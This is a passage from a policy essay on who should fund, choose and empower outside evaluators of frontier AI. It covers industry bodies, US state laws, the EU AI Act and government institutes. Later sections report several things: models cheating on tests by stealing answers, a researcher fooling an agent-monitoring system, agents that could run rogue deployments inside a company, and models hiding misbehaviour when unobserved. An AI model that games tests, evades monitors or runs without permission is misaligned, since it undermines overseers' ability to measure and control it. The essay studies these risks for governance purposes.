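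The trust protects members much better than an annual fee would, since Meta can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by withholding that year's money. But the trust will eventually need more money, and Meta decides whether to provide it. Meta also controls what the board sees. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Meta declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content and ended its US fact-checking programme. The board later criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them, because its binding power covers only individual posts. An AI developer could similarly offer to accept outsiders' verdicts on single tests while keeping control of the danger thresholds.

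### Who pays, sits and decides in AI

| Body | Who pays | Who sits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Member developers | Member developers |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropists | An outside non-profit ran it at first | The administrator |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators contribute staff time | Testing organisations | Testing organisations |
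| Partnership on AI | Companies and foundations | Companies, charities and academics | Its board, but members can ignore its advice |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Industry backers | Experts in AI, education and health | The institute |

The Frontier Model Forum is a useful trade body. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to a developer's own processes, not a replacement for them. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, based on what they expect to be most informative. This is a fair description of current practice, and it leaves every important choice with the developer. When the Forum named its first executive director in 2023, it also promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives, according to *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce Executive*. Advisers can broaden a trade body's thinking, but they don't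 make it a shared institute unless its members have to respond to their advice.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund came closer to HEI's pattern. The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to it. A press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation names the philanthropic partners as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Estonian billionaire Jaan Tallinn and two foundations. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the fund. This kept the companies separate from decisions on individual grants, but Koivula and Tlaie describe it only as the initial arrangement. If the Forum managed the grants itself, its members would both choose and pay the researchers. The fund is also small, since HEI receives more each year than the fund's entire initial sum, and it has no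 government sponsor to counterbalance the developers.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the AEF-1 standard, is made up of testers rather than developers, so it is unlikely to be neutral between them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January, also takes the testers' side. It was set up to press for outside audits of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

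Of these institutes, the Partnership on AI shares the most seats with outside groups. Large technology companies founded it in 2016 and brought charities and academics onto its board. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' influence on academics with the tobacco industry's, cites the resignation. One resignation doesn't prove the Partnership is useless, and its published guidance may have influenced people who never attended its meetings. But a charity that has a seat and no influence over decisions lends the companies its reputation and gets very little in return.

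Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute is newer and does plan to test products. KEYT describes it as an industry-backed, independent laboratory that will study risks to children, set safety benchmarks and inform parents. Like HEI, it has outside experts to oversee industry-funded work. Its subject is narrower than frontier AI, and much of its testing may need only publicly available products, so it should depend less on developers for access than METR does.

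### Proposals for an AI institute

None of the recent proposals copies HEI closely. The AI Assessment Fund would separate sponsors from decisions, as HEI does, but it would lack the government as an equal sponsor and a second committee that reviews every study. Both could be added, and cost would not be much of an obstacle, because HEI's whole annual income is about what a single large developer would contribute to the fund.

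In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that American brokers pay for and the SEC supervises. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). FINRA makes rules for brokers and punishes those who break them, whereas HEI only produces evidence. A body like FINRA would have more power over developers than one like HEI, so developers would have more reason to try to control it.

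Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes an institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year, funded by an endowment that donors cannot take back rather than by annual money from industry or government. At a typical payout of 4% a year, the endowment would need to be $300 million. His model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. He argues that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus and that government bodies are politically fragile, pointing out that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government repurposed it.

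His second worry is a real problem for an AI version of HEI, which would need a government willing to pay half its costs for decades. HEI's record makes his first worry less convincing, at least where industry is not the only sponsor. Wallsten's institute would also not depend on access as METR does, but only because it would not test models. It would instead study companies' incentives, check whether their safety frameworks change what they do, and establish the facts after an incident.

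*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants discussed insurers and Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company, as possible examples to follow. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them, much as HEI's review committee comments on work it did not commission.

A shared AI institute would also have to decide whose questions go into its research plan. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that current schemes for outside testing concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. Organisations that use AI built by others rarely get the information they need to test it in their own setting. A hospital, for example, may care more about whether last week's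 update made a model worse at reading patients' notes than about whether the model could help build a weapon. If only developers, testers and a security agency wrote the plan, they would probably leave out the hospital's question.

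## Laws that license testers or make testing compulsory

A shared institute could choose evaluators fairly and pay them well, but it couldn't make a developer let them in. A law can. It can add five things to a voluntary arrangement:

- a duty to be tested, so that a developer can't simply decline
- a right of access, so that the evaluator doesn't need the developer's goodwill to see the evidence
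- control over who may test, usually through a licence or a register
- penalties for refusing a test or lying about the results
- protection for employees who tell a tester about a problem

None of the American laws described below fully provides all five.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises four layers of checks: controls on its own models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside assessment of whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports.

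Companies that signed the White House AI accord promise to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That clause doesn't specify who picks the evaluator, what the evaluator may see or whether the public can read the report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company could keep its promise by giving an evaluator the access that METR has at Anthropic, or by hiring a consultant for a week to read its procedures and write a private letter to the board.

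The "Super Intelligence" safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed gives no outside body the power to punish a company that breaks it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

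The board committees may still be useful, because a manager can easily ignore an evaluator who criticises the manager's work and reports to no one else, and directors who have read a warning will find it harder to claim they knew nothing. A public promise can also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise this vague. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

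### The case for licensed private testers

Much of the idea of licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs) comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It then licenses several private regulators, each with its own methods, and every developer has to buy oversight from one of them. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcome and can withdraw their licences if they don't.

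Hadfield developed the proposal with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues for a related system that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. In Ball's version, developers join voluntarily and get protection from some lawsuits in return. The non-profit Fathom has turned his approach into a model bill.

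Supporters point out that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it. A law that spelled out tests for chatbots in 2023 would have been little help with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. An IVO could change its tests within weeks. It could also pay for scarce experts more easily than a government department can, and competition between IVOs would give each a reason to improve its methods.

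Whether competition helps depends on what the IVOs compete for. If developers choose among them, an IVO can win business by being fast, cheap and undemanding. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance for this reason. Under Hadfield's system, an IVO that let its standards slip would lose its licence, but only if the government noticed.

For rare disasters, an IVO's record might not show whether it is careful. Suppose the government wants each developer's yearly chance of causing a mass-casualty disaster to be no higher than 1 in 10,000. A careful IVO keeps the chance at that level, while a careless one lets it rise to 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. Each oversees five developers for 20 years, or 100 developer-years in total. The careful IVO then has a 99% chance of a clean record (0.9999¹⁰⁰), and the careless one has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the government could easily be unable to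 tell them apart after two decades.

A government would therefore have to judge IVOs on something it can observe sooner. It could repeat a random sample of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or hire people to attack the safeguards that an IVO had approved. Either would require government staff who understand the technology, which would reduce the saving that supporters hope for.

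### Five American measures

| Measure | Must developers be tested? | Who selects and pays the tester | Who licenses testers | Who can dismiss the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, the largest ones | Typically the developer | The federal government | Probably the developer, by hiring another IVO |
| Connecticut's pilot | No, but certification helps in court | Typically the developer | The state's consumer-protection department | Probably the developer, by hiring another IVO |
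| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Nobody | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | The company being assessed | A state agency designates IVOs | The client; the agency can also end an IVO's designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | The company being audited | A state agency registers auditors | The client; the agency can also remove an auditor from the register |

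Under every measure in the table, the company being assessed can usually switch to another tester. The measures differ mainly in whether the company must hire a tester at all and whether the state can stop a bad tester from working.

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, is the only one of the five that would both require developers to be tested and license the testers. According to AI Frontiers, the largest developers would have to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. A developer couldn't suppress a harsh report that had already gone to the government, but it could still hire a more lenient IVO the following year.

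Connecticut enacted its version in the spring. The consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot lasting several years, and a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not shield it completely. With so few IVOs, the state could easily assign them to companies at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. But certification is optional, so a company that disliked its assigned IVO might leave the pilot.

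### Illinois makes an annual audit compulsory

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require frontier developers to undergo independent audits. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that those laws only require large developers to describe how they use outside testers. A developer could comply by describing very little.

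The Illinois duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets these terms for the audit:

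1. The developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts on frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor reads it on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
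3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The report names the people who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and carries the lead auditor's signature.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

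Illinois auditors have a legal right to see relevant documents, which is a big step beyond the arrangements that AI companies had negotiated with evaluators. The named staff and the signature also match two of the criteria that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

The auditor checks only whether the developer met the Act's requirements, the most important of which is to write a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, so it could set the threshold for biological weapons too high for any model to reach, follow its framework exactly, and get a clean report. An evaluator who tested the model directly might reach a very different conclusion about the danger.

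Illinois also lets the developer replace the auditor every year without giving a reason, so the developer decides whether the auditor gets the next contract. A five-year appointment that only the attorney general could end early would fix most of this problem.

The penalties look small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit cost $10 million, which is at the low end of what large American companies pay for financial audits, a developer would save money by skipping it and paying the fine. Most probably wouldn't do so, because openly breaking a safety law would alarm customers and invite further lawsuits.

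The law goes further than most safety testing by requiring the framework to cover risks from models that a developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An auditor could therefore look into the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Who may an employee talk to?

Illinois protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must also run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors. According to the firm,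 New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

The Illinois list omits the outside auditor, though adding auditors would take only one line. The engineer in the earlier example knows that a monitoring system stopped recording for two days. If she reasonably believes that this created a serious danger, she can tell the attorney general, but the section on whistleblowers doesn't expressly protect her if she tells the auditor, who is best placed to check. SB 315 also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and that might cover her. She would probably want a lawyer's opinion first, which is enough to keep many people quiet.

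California gives employees a stronger remedy against retaliation. Wilson Sonsini points out that covered employees there can sue the developer themselves and recover their legal fees, so they don't have to wait for the attorney general to act.

### California's two laws on testers

The legislature's record, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), shows that California's SB 813 passed. A committee shelved the bill in May 2025, the Senate revived it in January 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September. This contradicts AI Frontiers, which wrote that the bill had failed.

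The bill's original reward for developers did not become law, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets readers trace how it changed. Early versions had the attorney general approve "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" that would certify AI models. At first, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

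This probably made the law safer but less attractive to developers. If a certificate could save a developer $100 million in court, the developer would have a strong reason to look for an IVO that gave certificates easily. A weaker reward reduces that incentive, but it also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO at all. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework", and the law's text expressly doesn't require anyone to use an IVO.

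The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. It must report every year on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence.

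The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults consumer, labour and civil society groups separately, "as appropriate". Engineers know which tests are feasible, and rivals may object to a standard that suits only one company. But the companies could all prefer an easy standard, and the people with the most reason to object are not guaranteed a seat on the working groups.

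AB 1405, a companion law, works more like a professional register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with the same agency. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's tests of what a model can do would probably fall outside that definition, unless a developer used them to show compliance.

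Auditors need to provide little more than information and a fee to register, but they then have to follow several rules on independence. They may not audit their own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. They may not seek a job with the company during the audit, and anyone who worked there on the subject of the audit has to wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so an auditor can plan during the audit to apply for a job there as soon as it ends.

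AB 1405 requires registered auditors to state in their reports what they couldn't assess and where their access fell short. But the reports go to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. The law also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct to the state, such as a partner deleting an unfavorable finding.

Licensed accountants can meet most of these duties by following their own profession's standards. This makes sense for independence, where accountants have far more experience than AI testers. It may also make it easy for the big accounting firms to enter a field where the hard part is finding out what a model can do.

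### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but it doesn't require an outsider to do it. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests.

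There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. It can also skip it if it looked early and failed to find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offered poor terms might get no applicants.

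The developer selects the evaluator under the Code, as it does in Illinois. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can propose another way of doing so.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer can't choose or dismiss these experts.

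A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how it will use that power.

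Article 92 lets the Commission decide when to evaluate a model but doesn't require it to test every new one. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, so an incident like the Hugging Face attack might fall outside the Commission's reach until the company sold the model in Europe. The Commission needs experts too, and some of the best-qualified candidates, such as SecureBio, also work with developers. A strict reading of "independent" could therefore leave it with few candidates to appoint.

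### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't need developers' money because their governments fund them. Those governments also appoint their leaders and can close them. Both institutes can employ people cleared to see classified intelligence, which helps when a test concerns nuclear weapons or state hackers.

But both institutes relied on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models. The US institute signed its first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A developer that regretted such an agreement could give the testers less time or an older version of the model, and the institute couldn't fine it. Like METR, the institutes still need developers to agree to further testing.

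Funding and staffing also limit government testing institutes. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, about a seventh of what donors pledged to METR in six months of 2026. Budgets are only part of the difficulty, since a developer can offer a skilled tester shares and a much higher salary than a civil servant earns. People trained at an institute may leave to work for the companies it tests, and some of its staff will know while writing their reports that they could do the same.

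Political direction is the hardest limit to remove. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The change left the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks intact, but ministers had changed its agenda without any finding that the subjects they dropped were unimportant.

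The American change went further. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it also gave the centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Accountants would call this an advocacy threat, because a body that defends American AI companies abroad has some reason not to publish evidence that a foreign regulator could use against them. This doesn't show that CAISI has held anything back. Its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek found them weaker and less secure than American ones, which may well be accurate. Outsiders can check that finding because anyone can download the models, but they can't check an evaluation of an unreleased American model in the same way.

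A legislature could give an institute the same right of access as the Commission, so that it no longer depended on invitations. This would not limit ministers' influence over the institute, so the law could also give the director a fixed term, let the institute publish without a minister's approval, and require the government to explain publicly whenever it told the institute to stop studying a risk.

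## Whether such structures can govern frontier AI evaluations

An oversight body governs a decision if its findings change what the developer is allowed to do, and only informs the decision if someone else is free to ignore those findings. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only informed OpenAI, which could have released the model whatever METR wrote. If a law had made OpenAI wait until a panel was satisfied, the same tests would have helped to govern the release. The Health Effects Institute has only ever informed decisions, because the EPA sets the limits on pollution.

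Governing evaluations therefore takes two powers: deciding who tests what and when, and attaching consequences to the results. The argument that a multi-stakeholder body could do both needs six premises:

1. Selection and payment can be arranged so that developers cannot reward leniency.
2. Enough competent people have no disabling ties to developers.
3. These people can obtain the evidence and report it.
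4. The tests measure the risk well enough to support a finding.
5. The review is fast enough to matter.
6. Someone acts on the findings.

The argument needs all six premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only 26% (0.8⁶). The premises aren't independent, since one good law could make several of them more likely to hold. A body that only informs doesn't need the last premise, and it can tolerate more weakness in the others because an incomplete finding may still be useful.

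### Removing the reward for leniency

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this can be done. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% once plants could no longer choose and pay their auditors and someone checked the auditors' work.

However, Gujarat's auditors worked for hundreds of plants, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. These developers could easily act together against a scheme they disliked, for instance by lobbying for a smaller levy or a friendlier administrator. They can also reward evaluators with things other than fees. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts free tokens from developers, so it might fail a strict reading of the operational requirement.

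A shared body could solve the problem of tokens by using the levy to buy computing for all its evaluators. Collective pressure from developers is harder to remove. The Health Effects Institute dealt with it by having a second sponsor with opposing interests, and for AI that would have to be a government. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, warns in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators that need the labs' revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom promotes government-licensed testers, so he isn't neutral, but the incentive he describes is real.

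The first premise is probably true if a law makes the levy compulsory. Without one, a developer that dislikes the results can leave.

### Enough people without disabling ties

Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, had eight employees at the start of 2026 and about 30 by October, CNBC reports.

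Hiring is now a much bigger constraint than money. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August. If a shared body kept a permanent team of 20 at each of five developers, and each person cost $500,000 a year including overheads, it would need $50 million a year. That is less than the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. But the body would also need 100 evaluators, more than twice METR's entire staff.

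Developers also compete with evaluators for staff. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but base salaries exclude shares. If both employers pay a base salary of $400,000 and the developer adds $600,000 a year in shares, someone who spends four years at the evaluator gives up $2.4 million.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the teams are far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says of METR's team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners. Krell expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and they will leave some unread without anyone outside knowing which ones.

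Evaluators' personal and ideological ties can also cast doubt on their independence. METR disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI.

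Excluding everyone with any such tie would leave almost nobody, but the premise concerns only *disabling* ties, such as shares or a pending job application, through which the developer can still reward or punish the evaluator. These ties are usually to one company. Suppose that 30% of specialists have a disabling tie to any given developer, and that ties to different developers are independent. If a body excludes anyone tied to any of five developers, it keeps only 17% of the specialists (0.7⁵). If it instead bars people only from evaluating the companies they are tied to, 70% can still evaluate each developer, and only about one specialist in 400 is barred from evaluating all five.

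A shared body could move evaluators between companies, which a contract between one developer and one evaluator doesn't allow. It could also use academics, government agencies and civil society groups, which Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR can evaluate models as well. Evaluators' ties to developers therefore look manageable. But the shortage of evaluators does not look manageable for at least a year or two, so a body that started now would have to begin with a narrow list of risks.

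### Evidence and the freedom to report it

An evaluator working inside a developer can learn things about its safeguards that an outsider who can only prompt its models cannot. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR judged that current models, which do much of their reasoning in readable text, would find it very hard to do the same.

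Reporting what an evaluator learns is harder. When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment, it said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, according to METR. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in remarks quoted by ETV Bharat, that publishing what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and worsen the risks that worried METR. This objection is more serious than an appeal to trade secrets because someone who cares only about safety might agree with it.

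Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while everyone else gets a redacted one. A shared body could add a small panel to read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. Such a panel would have been useful in November, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

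Secrets are also more likely to leak when more people read them, and METR (2026) considered its two security incidents near misses. A panel could reduce this risk by reading the evidence at the developer's offices.

An evaluator also needs the developer's employees to tell it where to look. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

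Evaluators' current methods work best with an honest developer, but a body meant to govern developers has to plan for dishonest ones too. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR likewise acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

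### Whether the tests measure the risk

Evaluators with good access to a model may still be unable to tell how dangerous it is. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't consider any of its three time-horizon estimates for the model robust.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons have historically doubled every four months. At that pace, how evaluators score cheating can change the result as much as a year and a half of AI progress would.

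| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon (95% confidence interval) | Progress needed to get there from 11.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | – |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | About 11 months |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | More than 18 months |

Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall under the rule by two of the methods but not by the third. Either result would be reasonable, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but stealing the answer is also a worrying skill. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a governing body would have to settle those in advance too.

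Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results are informative outside the test settings. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching.

Tests also become less useful once models solve nearly every task, because they can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. According to METR, Anthropic had reached that point with most of its autonomy tests by February, so Anthropic based its judgement on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR said in a job advertisement that its own time-horizon suite was close to saturation and that it expected to be running a replacement over the next 6 to 18 months.

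New tests are expensive, because people have to do the tasks first to show how long they take. Sixty tasks of 40 hours each, with three people attempting each one, need 7,200 hours of work, or about $1.1 million at $150 an hour. If the tasks have to double in length every four months to keep up with the models, then a year later the same exercise would cost more than $8 million.

Good behaviour is even harder to interpret than ability. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model hides its misbehaviour. If a model that hides misbehaviour would pass a behaviour test 90% of the time, and one that hides nothing would pass 30% of the time,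 a pass should raise the estimated chance that the new model is hiding misbehaviour to 25%.

Still, evaluators can reach a sound finding even when a single measurement is unsound, because they can draw on other evidence, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information about how they used AI agents. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Evaluators can also still build tests that models fail. Newsroom America reports that in November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

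*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the accompanying METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), states in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A governing body would therefore need a rule for inconclusive results. A range of 11 to 270 hours would block a release if the developer has to show that the model is below the danger threshold, but allow it if the evaluator has to show that the model is above it. The choice between these rules depends on how much risk the public should accept, so better tests can't settle it, though they would make it matter less often.

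### Six weeks before a release

A developer might offer a new model, six weeks before release, to an institute that usually spends several years on a study. The developer's own staff would already have been using the model for ten weeks.

The institute can't follow its ordinary procedure, because just inviting and judging research proposals would take longer than six weeks. It would need to have a list of evaluators, signed contracts, a scoring method and a panel ready before the model arrived. It could then divide its 30 working days like this:

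- three days to set up secure access
- 20 days of testing, the minimum that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard says an independent evaluation often needs
- four days for the panel to examine the results
- three days for the developer to correct factual errors and for the institute to publish

This is possible, but it leaves no spare time for a surprise such as a model that cheats. Six weeks is also generous by current standards. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

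The institute can't establish in six weeks that the model is safe, so it would do best to check whether there is a reason to delay the release, list the tests it had no time for, and leave questions that take longer to its ordinary programme.

Whether the institute reports in time depends on the danger. It reports before the public has the model, which is early enough if the worry is that a member of the public will use it to make a weapon. But the report comes after 16 weeks of exposure to the danger that the model will copy itself inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. This second danger is credible. METR concluded from its study of four developers that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

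Delays of this length happen in practice. Sixteen weeks had passed when METR published its doubts about whether Anthropic's July models were still below the early warning threshold. METR says the evidence window for its Frontier Risk Report closed on 16 March. The report came out nine weeks later.

### Continuous assessment or a test of each model

Periodic assessment of a whole company detects different problems than the usual assessment of one model at its public release, and METR considers it much more promising for risks from misaligned models.

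| | Test of each model | Continuous assessment of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | What this version can do and how well its safeguards work | Weak monitoring, risky internal use, faults in training |
| Misses | Harm before release, and changes after the test | Abilities that nobody has tested closely |
| When it reports | Just before release, if at all | At set intervals, and after incidents |
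| Main pressure on evaluators | Too little time | Too much material, and growing familiarity with staff |
| Natural point for a decision | The release date | None, unless a rule creates one |

Testing each model needs fewer people than continuous assessment, which requires a team at every developer all year. If five developers each release four major models a year, 20 six-week reviews take 120 team-weeks, which three teams could cover if the releases were spread out.

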